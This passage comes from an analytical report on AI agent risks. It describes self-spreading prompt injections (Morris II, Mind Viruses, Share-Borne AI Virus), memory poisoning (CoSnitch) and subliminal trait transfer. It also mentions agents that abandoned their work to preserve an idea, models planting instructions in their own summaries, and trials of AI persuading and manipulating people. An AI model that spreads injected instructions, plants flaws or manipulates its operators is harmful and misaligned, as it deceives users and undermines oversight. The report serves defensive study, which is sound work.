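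Escaping doesn't help with any of these flaws because it stops text from running, and this text is meant to run. A schema can confirm that the answer is valid Python, but valid Python can still contain security holes. The protection has to come from reviewing the code, testing it and limiting what it can do.

The simplest measure is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence about security to every task, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working, secure code from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by about 16 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro by only one. In the test of Claude Code on 48 tasks, a similar request made the code more secure but less likely to work, so the rate of working, secure code rose by barely a point. A reminder is worth including, but most of the code in the harder test was still insecure or broken.

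Agents can also review their own work. Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in flawed code the agents had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. So an agent often knows enough to avoid a flaw but doesn't apply that knowledge while writing. The test included only flawed code, so it doesn't measure how often agents would raise false alarms.

A second model may notice flaws missed by the model that wrote the code. For 44% of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. A company could approach 44% only if it could tell which solution was secure, and a reviewing model won't always pick the right one. Human reviewers face the same difficulty and have far more code to read than before.

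Tests are useful if they include attacks. Kimi K3's 33 checks tested only whether the importer worked, and more checks of that kind would have found nothing. Asking the model again may not help either. Claude Code failed to produce working, secure code in all five sessions for six of its 48 tasks.

These measurements cover accidental flaws. A misaligned model that planted a flaw on purpose could choose a kind that tests and reviewers tend to miss, so the rates above are probably too optimistic for deliberate flaws.

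Limiting a program's privileges reduces the damage a flaw can cause, even when every reviewer misses it. The document importer could do little damage if the operating system allowed it to write only to its own folder. But a program must keep the privileges it needs for its job. A program that pays suppliers has to be able to move money, so a hidden flaw in it can still cause money to be sent wrongly.

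## Laboratory experiments: output that other AI models read or learn from

Language models don't strictly separate data from instructions, so a model can treat text written by another agent as instructions to follow. Agents increasingly read other agents' reports, shared documents, and notes from their own earlier sessions. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. Most of the evidence on the resulting harms comes from simulations.

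### Why escaping doesn't work on a model

Escaping protects a web page because browsers follow a fixed rule about which characters open a tag, but models have no such rule for which sentences are instructions. "Send the figures to Anna" is information if it appears in a letter the model is summarising, and an instruction if the user types it. A filter that deleted every sentence that could be an instruction would delete much of an ordinary business email.

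David C lists some partial substitutes. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority over anything in outside material, or mark that material, for instance by putting it between tags. These measures make prompt injection harder, but a model may still ignore them.

### Morris II, an early worm made of text

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one that consisted only of text and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. It spread between AI email assistants as follows:

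1. An attacker sends an email whose text makes a model copy that text into whatever it writes, along with private details from other emails.
2. The recipient's email software stores the message in a searchable database.
3. When the user later wants help with another email, the software searches the database for related messages and adds them to the model's prompt. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
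4. If the search picks up the attacker's email, the model writes a draft that contains the copied text and the private details. The draft goes to someone else, whose software stores it in turn.

The model needs no network access because the email software sends the messages. The private details go to the user's correspondents rather than the attacker, so the likely harm is embarrassment.

The original experiments used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with 50 emails from one researcher's account. The worm reached a new assistant about once in every 2 to 20 emails, depending on how many stored messages the software retrieved. Retrieving more messages made the worm more likely to be among them, but made the model less likely to copy it exactly.

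A later version of the paper tested the worm on the model Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. When the software retrieved 20 messages at a time, Cohen and colleagues found that about one in five replies carried the worm. That rate is enough for an outbreak if people send many emails. An assistant that replied to ten different people would infect two other assistants on average, provided everyone used similar software.

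They also passed the worm through a chain of 20 employees, assuming that the software retrieved it every time. The assistants copied the text and leaked data in more than 90% of attempts up to the eleventh transfer from one assistant to another. The rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth.

A worm of this kind has to reproduce itself, which makes it easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and its output. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. At that rate, a firm whose assistants wrote 10,000 harmless emails a day would have about 150 daily false alarms.

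These models are now old, and the researchers attacked an application they had written themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* accurately describes the work as proof that such a worm is feasible, since nobody had observed one spreading on public email systems. The copied text was also visible in the drafts, so anyone who read a draft before sending it would probably have noticed it.

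### Ideas that spread through conversation

Newer experiments use agents that write to each other directly. In *Mind Viruses*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could persuade other agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. They had a language model write many candidate texts, kept those that spread best and repeated the process.

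In one set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One of them started with an idea to promote and could only message the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread widely. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents that adopted the idea abandoned their work and wrote scripts to preserve it, though agents tried to contact outside systems in only one of 20 trials. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest.

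The other set-up was a chain of short meetings between pairs of agents. After each meeting the software wiped the conversation, so an idea survived only if the agent had written it into a file. Here the researchers also tested four texts that asked for an action, from writing an advertisement to deleting the user's files. All four spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, and after a small early drop the infection rate stayed roughly constant from one meeting to the next.

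Agents spread the text more often when they had saved it in their standing instructions, a file that they could edit and that the software loaded at the start of every session. These agents infected their next partner 55% of the time. For agents that had saved the text in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because they never brought it up again. The agents weren't assigned to these groups at random, so some of the difference may have other causes, but the result is still a good reason to stop agents from rewriting their own standing instructions.

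If each contact passes an idea on with probability p, the number of agents with the idea grows only when each agent that has it meets more than 1/p others. If p is 55%, two contacts would be enough.

Greater ability didn't reliably protect a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the action texts, while GPT-5.4, which had resisted the idea of AI dominance, was about as susceptible to them as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

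Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions stopped the spread almost completely. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new texts that could overcome it. Some warned agents even persuaded their infected partners to delete the text. Agents with a task also spread the texts less, often because they forgot about them.

The researchers had little success when agents communicated through posts on a simulated social network. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the text. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful case. They call the threat real but currently limited, which fits their results.

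### Documents that pass between assistants

Agents can also infect each other without exchanging messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person has their own assistant with a private memory, and the assistants only read and write documents that their users share. An assistant reads a poisoned document, saves the attacker's goal in its memory and later writes the goal into an unrelated document. Another person's assistant then reads that document.

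The researchers ran four models in 36 simulated workplaces and households of 3 to 12 people, starting each simulation with one poisoned document. They had developed the attack text for each model in separate simulations. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a chain of infections continues at each hop, corrected for simulations that ended while the chain was still going.

| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs that reached hop 1 | Runs that reached hop 2 | Runs that reached hop 4 | Chance of continuing per hop |
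|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

If S(1) is the share of runs that reach hop 1 and p is the chance of continuing, the share that reaches hop h is:

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

For GPT-5.6 Luna, this gives 0.80 × 0.71³, or about 29%, at hop 4, compared with the observed 24%. The number of remaining Luna chains halves about every two hops, while the number for DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly falls.

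Assistants that read an infected document usually adopted its goal, from 69% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The goal spread more slowly than these rates suggest because infected assistants often wrote clean documents. In larger simulations with 30 people and three poisoned documents, the goal still reached 60–80% of the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. One document in a DeepSeek simulation stayed infectious for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the assistant may read an infected document again.

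These results probably overstate the danger for fully sandboxed agents. The attack text told each assistant to send its new documents to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a clean copy of the attack text into each one. A sandbox without network access prevents this. The assistants would have to reproduce the text themselves, and it deteriorates each time they pass it on because they summarise and reword it.

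It also shows what a persistent attacker can achieve, not what happens by chance. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find a text that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. They stopped trying with Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching the second hop. They conclude that stronger models make an attack more expensive but don't rule it out. One success after a long search is weak evidence for that conclusion, but the unsuccessful search on Grok 4.6 doesn't show that it is immune.

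According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that while it was training its models against attacks, injections had emerged that copied themselves into email, files and Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation.

Once text has spread, removing the agent that started it may not be enough. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a simulated group of agents that still failed after the original attackers had been dealt with, because the agents they had infected carried on. Stricter defences can also cause problems, because agents that distrust every message from other agents will ignore some good advice. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier paper cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), found that measures against spreading instructions can make agents worse at working together.

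### Stored memory and the CoSnitch flaw

An agent can also pass instructions to its own later sessions. A model retains nothing between sessions, so the software around it saves notes from one session and adds them to the prompt in the next. Even a fully sandboxed agent can have this kind of memory, because software outside the sandbox saves the notes. If the mailbox assistant had such a memory, a hostile email could distort its summaries long after the manager had deleted the email.

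Varonis found a flaw of this type, CoSnitch, in Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, and reported it to Microsoft in December 2025. The United Nations University explains that a web page could contain instructions that its readers didn't notice. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, it could save those instructions in its memory, and they then affected later sessions, even on other devices. Changing the password didn't help, because the attacker no longer needed access to the account.

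Privacy Guides' *Windows Copilot Hacks Itself to Steal Your Data in a Single Click* (2026) explains that the instructions stored in Copilot's memory could make it leak its answers every time or alter their content. Altering an answer involves no suspicious web request that an app could block, and the poisoned memory left nothing in files or network logs for security software to flag.

Users could, however, find a foreign entry in Copilot's memory themselves. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026) notes that Copilot's settings list every stored memory, that users can delete them, and that foreign entries tend to stand out. Few people look at this list. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, an alert from the country's cybersecurity agency, recommends checking it periodically. This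 is sensible even after a fix, since blocking new entries doesn't necessarily remove old ones.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers on 18 August 2026, and Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited it. CoSnitch shows that a commercial product would save a stranger's instructions as its own memory, but not how often the attack worked or how many users it could have fooled. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other such flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version. These combined lasting memory with data leaks and have since been patched.

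Instructions in memory can also come from the model itself. When an agent nears the limit on how much text its model can take in at once, its software has the model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. Willison relays a 2026 report that OpenAI caught some models planting instructions for themselves in these summaries during training. A scanner that checks only outside material would miss these instructions.

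### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments described so far, the receiving model had to read an instruction, but training can also transfer a trait through text that contains no instruction and doesn't mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything else. The researchers then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the numbers that remained. The student (GPT-4.1 nano) named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

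Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no comparable change, so number lists in general weren't the cause. A model also didn't pick up the preference when the researchers only put the numbers in its prompt, which means the effect depends on training. The effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers.

The effect also occurred when earlier training had made the teacher model malicious. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output, but some student models trained on the rest still recommended crime and violence.

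The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, the models developers start from before further training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, apparently because they had the same starting point. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from a hidden code that any reader could learn.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers on which a model's behaviour depends. Giving the teacher a trait shifts how it responds to everything, including requests for numbers. When the student learns to imitate those responses, it tends to shift in the same direction and so picks up the trait. They proved that this holds for one sufficiently small training step, whatever the training data are about. The theorem explains why a trait can transfer, but it doesn't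 guarantee transfer in real training, which takes many steps.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found strict limits on the effect. They repeated the number experiment on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, training each student on 10,000 examples. The effect appeared in both, and for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had found, but not in a third model, Llama 3.1.

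Their title refers to a cheap training method called LoRA. It leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are small tables of numbers, α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank r limits how complicated the addition can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA removed the effect.

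The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing text at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student reached 50.4% when both training and testing included the usual line about being Qwen, but 12.9% when the researchers left that line out of the test. The student had learned to associate the preference with words that appeared throughout training, and switching off LoRA's addition at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

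Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour, which is fair, but the effect can still be strong. When they trained the student with a system prompt line calling it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that line and in 0.9% under the Qwen line. A developer who tested such a student with the wrong system prompt would conclude that the behaviour had not been transmitted.

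The title also overstates the evidence. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the experiments on small open models can't show why the effect appeared in GPT-4.1. Many developers use LoRA, so an effect that occurs only with LoRA could still matter in practice.

In both papers, students trained entirely on the output of one teacher with a strong, deliberately chosen trait. Developers usually mix data from many sources, which may dilute the effect. Neither experiment measures how often traits pass between models this way in commercial training.

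The number filter in these experiments removed every word about owls or wolves, but the trait still got through because it was spread over thousands of harmless answers. A three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits, so 10,000 answers with three numbers each can carry about 300,000 bits. Limiting each answer therefore does little when a student learns from all of them.

According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) stopped the transfer by excluding from training the tokens that the teacher and student would have predicted differently. This is promising for a developer with access to both models, but nobody can apply it to text whose author is unknown.

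### Separation, labels and the choice of training data

The warning in *Mind Viruses* produced the most encouraging result for separating instructions from data inside a model. It adds almost no overhead, and every developer who connects agents should include one. But the paper tested it on only a few models, and a longer search might find a text that gets past it. In the separate document experiments, the search for a text that would spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants also had little success at first.

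Developers can make this separation firmer by enforcing it in software. If an agent has no permission to edit its standing instructions, no text it reads can change them. Software can also require the user to approve each new memory. This slows an assistant in learning its user's habits, and people may approve entries without reading them. But it would have given Copilot's users a chance to notice the attacker's entries.

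Provenance labels, which record where text came from, let software apply such rules automatically. The software can store the label separately from the text, where a model can't alter it. The software might then refuse to save anything from a stranger's web page as a memory.

When a model rewrites text, the text's sources become hard to trace. If it summarizes forty emails, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a particular sentence. The safe rule is to trust the summary no more than its least trusted source. Under this rule, almost every summary in the mailbox example would count as a stranger's text. The manager would learn very little from that label, but the ticketing system could use it to require confirmation before cancelling a room.

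When text has no label showing its source, a classifier can try to predict the source from the wording. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested one that checks whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions. An attacker who knew about the check could try to write in the user's voice.

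The source of training data matters more than its content, because a filter may find nothing wrong with the text. Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who knows which model wrote the data can largely prevent subliminal transfer by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's. The student can still learn traits that the text openly displays.

The simplest rule is not to train on output from a model whose behaviour the developer doesn't trust. Following it raises costs, because text from earlier models is plentiful and cheap. A company's own models are the most convenient teachers, but they are also the most likely to share a base model with the student. The rule is easiest to follow for data a company generates itself, because text collected from the web rarely comes with a reliable record of which model, if any, wrote it.

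## Randomised trials: how far AI text changes what people believe and do

An agent's answer can do harm even when every program handles it correctly, because a person may believe it and act on it. Randomised trials can show how often text alone changes someone's mind, which the AI-box role-plays couldn't. The trials compare people who talk to a persuasive AI with people who talk to a human persuader or have a harmless chat.

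### Informing, persuading, manipulating and deceiving

Any useful answer changes what its reader believes, so influence isn't harmful in itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) drew the distinctions that Google DeepMind's later trials use. It defines persuasion as influencing a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could in theory resist, whereas coercion works through threats or other irresistible incentives.

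Persuasion is rational when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage someone's ability to decide. Deception is a kind of manipulation that creates a false belief. Informing someone, in the ordinary sense, means giving them facts without steering them towards a conclusion.

Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. A fitness coach may cite good research and shame the client in the same session. Rational persuasion can also cause harm, for instance if someone is persuaded by sound reasons to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. On this account, manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because the manipulator tries to get around their judgement.

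In the mailbox example, the planted "Friday" needs no argument to deceive the manager, who believes it because the summaries are usually right. Most of the trials study how text changes an opinion that a person already holds, which is harder. These trials don't show how readily people accept a plain false statement from a source they trust.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. All four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting data.

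Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic, which showed how much ratings move without any argument.

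The AI persuaders were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
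| Best crowd workers | 87 | Reached the top tenth in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | A further eight hours or so with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 or 14 points. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the ten proposals themselves and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The most persuasive individual among the crowd workers and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups.

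The fourth experiment tested whether people would give away real money, though only in small sums. It used 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p.

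When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new donation. This fading is reassuring about an election many months away, but much less so about an operator who approves a payment a minute after reading the agent's reasons for it.

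### A limit on length and speed

The researchers tried two ways of closing the gap between AI and experts. One was coaching, in which debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

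The other was to slow the AI down and shorten its messages. Unrestricted, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers delayed the AI's replies to match and cut their average length to 55 words. The restricted AI then tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of under two points.

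This result is the most useful one here for designing output-side controls because it tests one directly. The limit removed the AI's whole advantage over experts, but the AI still had an effect of nearly ten points, as large as that of the best-prepared humans in the study.

Judging by the average lengths, the restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900. Its text fell by more than 80%, but its persuasive effect fell by about 30%. Influence doesn't shrink in proportion to the amount of output.

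The drop probably occurred because the AI had less room for facts. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and participants rated its arguments much weaker and reported learning much less. Across all the human and AI groups, persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

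The limit would need more work before it could be a product feature. The experiment changed length and speed together, so nobody knows which mattered more. The models followed length instructions only loosely, and the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average. A real control would need software to enforce a hard cap on length. It would also need to cap the number of replies, since an agent could otherwise spread a long argument over many short messages.

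### What makes AI text persuasive

The instruction to supply information came from an earlier and much larger set of trials. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for models told to focus on facts and evidence. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the reader's moral values, moved opinion less than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

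Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a sandboxed agent that knows nothing about its reader is only slightly less persuasive than one that does. Training mattered more. The researchers raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9 by picking the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. That put it level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so an agent doesn't have to be especially capable to be persuasive.

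The trials also compared conversations with a single 200-word message. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. By that measure, an agent that submits one report and cannot reply would still have at least about two-thirds of the influence of one that can argue back.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

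The false claims do not appear to have made the text more persuasive. In one test, a model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be largely a by-product of trying to make a great many claims, so targeting them is a poor way to reduce persuasion.

### Manipulation on purpose

The AI in those experiments argued openly from information, whether true or false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of deliberate manipulation. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and tested it on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or health supplements.

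Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had the same kind of hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent anything. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was told to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. The extra manipulation usually made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. The exceptions included health, where more people switched sides when the model was told to manipulate. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with people changing their minds less, and sowing doubt about their surroundings was correlated with changing them more, but these correlations may not be causal.

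*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reported a similar result from a much smaller trial of 233 people. Agents with hidden aims shifted people's preferences towards harmful options, and adding established manipulation tactics did not increase the harm. A filter that caught every guilt trip and false deadline could therefore leave most of the influence in place.

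It is uncertain how well this generalises. In Google DeepMind's trial, the AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. The funds and supplements were also fictitious, because harming anyone would have been unethical.

Steering can be even stronger when people have no firm opinion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did. When it was also told to hide the promotion, the share fell to 40.7%, but only about one person in seven reported noticing any bias.

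This trial is probably the closest of these to an operator's everyday work. Someone who asks an agent to recommend a supplier or a software package usually has no favourite. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books had no special merit. But a poor choice of e-book does the reader little harm, and people may be more careful when a choice matters.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

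All these trials guaranteed that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it has to arise naturally. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they switched some participants, without their knowledge, to a version that looked for natural openings in conversations to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

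Eight weeks of this moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Some of the people who had used the normal chatbot were also given a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points and the scale by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the earlier effect on the scale.

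Part of the gap is a matter of exposure. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving the argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those who received it because of their assignment is:

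0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Rarity therefore explains a factor of two, but the open conversation was still about five times as strong. The covert conversations also contained much less argument. Sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and the covert ones were asides in a discussion of something else. The effect may also have faded, since it looked larger among people who had had an opening within a day of the final survey.

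People whose usual topics offered the most openings for covert arguments received 2.4 times as many as those whose topics offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further, so repetition didn't seem to increase the effect. Even with this restrained approach, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

I see no conflict between this result and the expert-persuader experiments. Those experiments measure how strong an argument is once people sit through it, while this one measures how rarely people do so when an assistant has to bring up politics while helping them plan a holiday.

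### From members of the public to operators

The participants in these trials were members of the public, mostly paid by the session, who talked about policy, charity, shopping or similar subjects. None of them was responsible for guarding anything. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention the danger that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it, but their experiments didn't test that. Nobody tried to persuade the debaters, so their part in the trials doesn't test it either.

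A 14-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't translate directly into a 14% chance that an operator will approve a bad request. Someone who moves from 20 to 34 is still opposed, and an operator with a firm rule against releasing passwords may start much closer to zero.

Operators also have defences that the participants lacked. They can read logs, run tests, ask a colleague or wait a day, whereas participants in Google DeepMind's trial could not leave the browser window. Many of an operator's questions, such as whether a program passes its tests, have answers that somebody can check, while no such test can settle whether a housing policy is a good idea.

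Other differences make operators easier to influence. The covert chatbot struggled to find chances to persuade, but an agent asking for approval has one in every message, because its text is about the decision the operator must make. Operators also depend on the agent for much of what they know about the task, and they usually want the task finished. An agent that handles thousands of requests may need only one mistaken approval to cause harm.

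*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found in trials on conspiracy theories that frequent AI users were harder to persuade and that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. Many operators probably both use AI often and trust it, so their experience with AI could make them either harder or easier to persuade.

Operators who don't check an agent's claims seem likely to miss false ones in a fast, fact-filled conversation, as trial participants did. Defences that screen only for manipulative language also seem likely to remain weak in this setting. No trial has yet tested whether an agent can persuade trained staff to break a written rule. Until one does, designers should assume that an agent's arguments can influence operators by some unknown amount.

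### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Disclosure is worth requiring for other reasons, but it has a poor record as a defence against persuasion. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), early studies disagreed about its effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a written argument for a policy, with or without a label. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds.

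*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) also found that an AI label did not make a chatbot less persuasive in conversation. In its trial of 1,500 UK adults, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should conceal its aim. Opinion in that group moved by only 6.3 points.

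Even a vague warning can make AI text less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. This warning cut the change in participants' political opinions by about half, with no significant loss of trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for did not detectably reduce the change further.

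The shopping trial gives reason not to expect too much from disclosure. When people were told that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those books was labelled "Sponsored", the share who chose one fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could have been chance. Perhaps people resist an attack on their political views more than a sales pitch for a book that sounds enjoyable.

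Labelling text as AI-written doesn't help an operator, who already knows that. Disclosing the agent's aim would help more, but only if someone knows it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. But the developer's instructions won't reveal the agent's aim if an outsider has hijacked the agent or if it has aims of its own.

A general warning doesn't have that problem and takes almost no effort to add. But the participants saw it at most a few times, while an operator might see it on every approval screen for a year and stop reading it. The trials tested warnings only on AI instructed to persuade. They don't show whether warned people become better at telling good advice from bad or just discount both, and an operator who discounts good advice benefits less from the agent.

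### Fact-checking and corrections

Checking facts weakens an argument built on false claims to some extent. Costello and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

Adding an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the increase in belief to about 4.6 points and left the AI nearly as good at debunking. Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the conspiracy theory and sometimes argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect, although false claims had fallen from 22.8% to 5.9% of the total.

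True statements produced the rest of the effect. A model can imply something false by picking out suspicious-looking facts, leaving out the context and placing them side by side, a technique psychologists call paltering.

A checker that assesses one claim at a time will pass all of it, so even a perfect checker might leave much of the persuasion in place.

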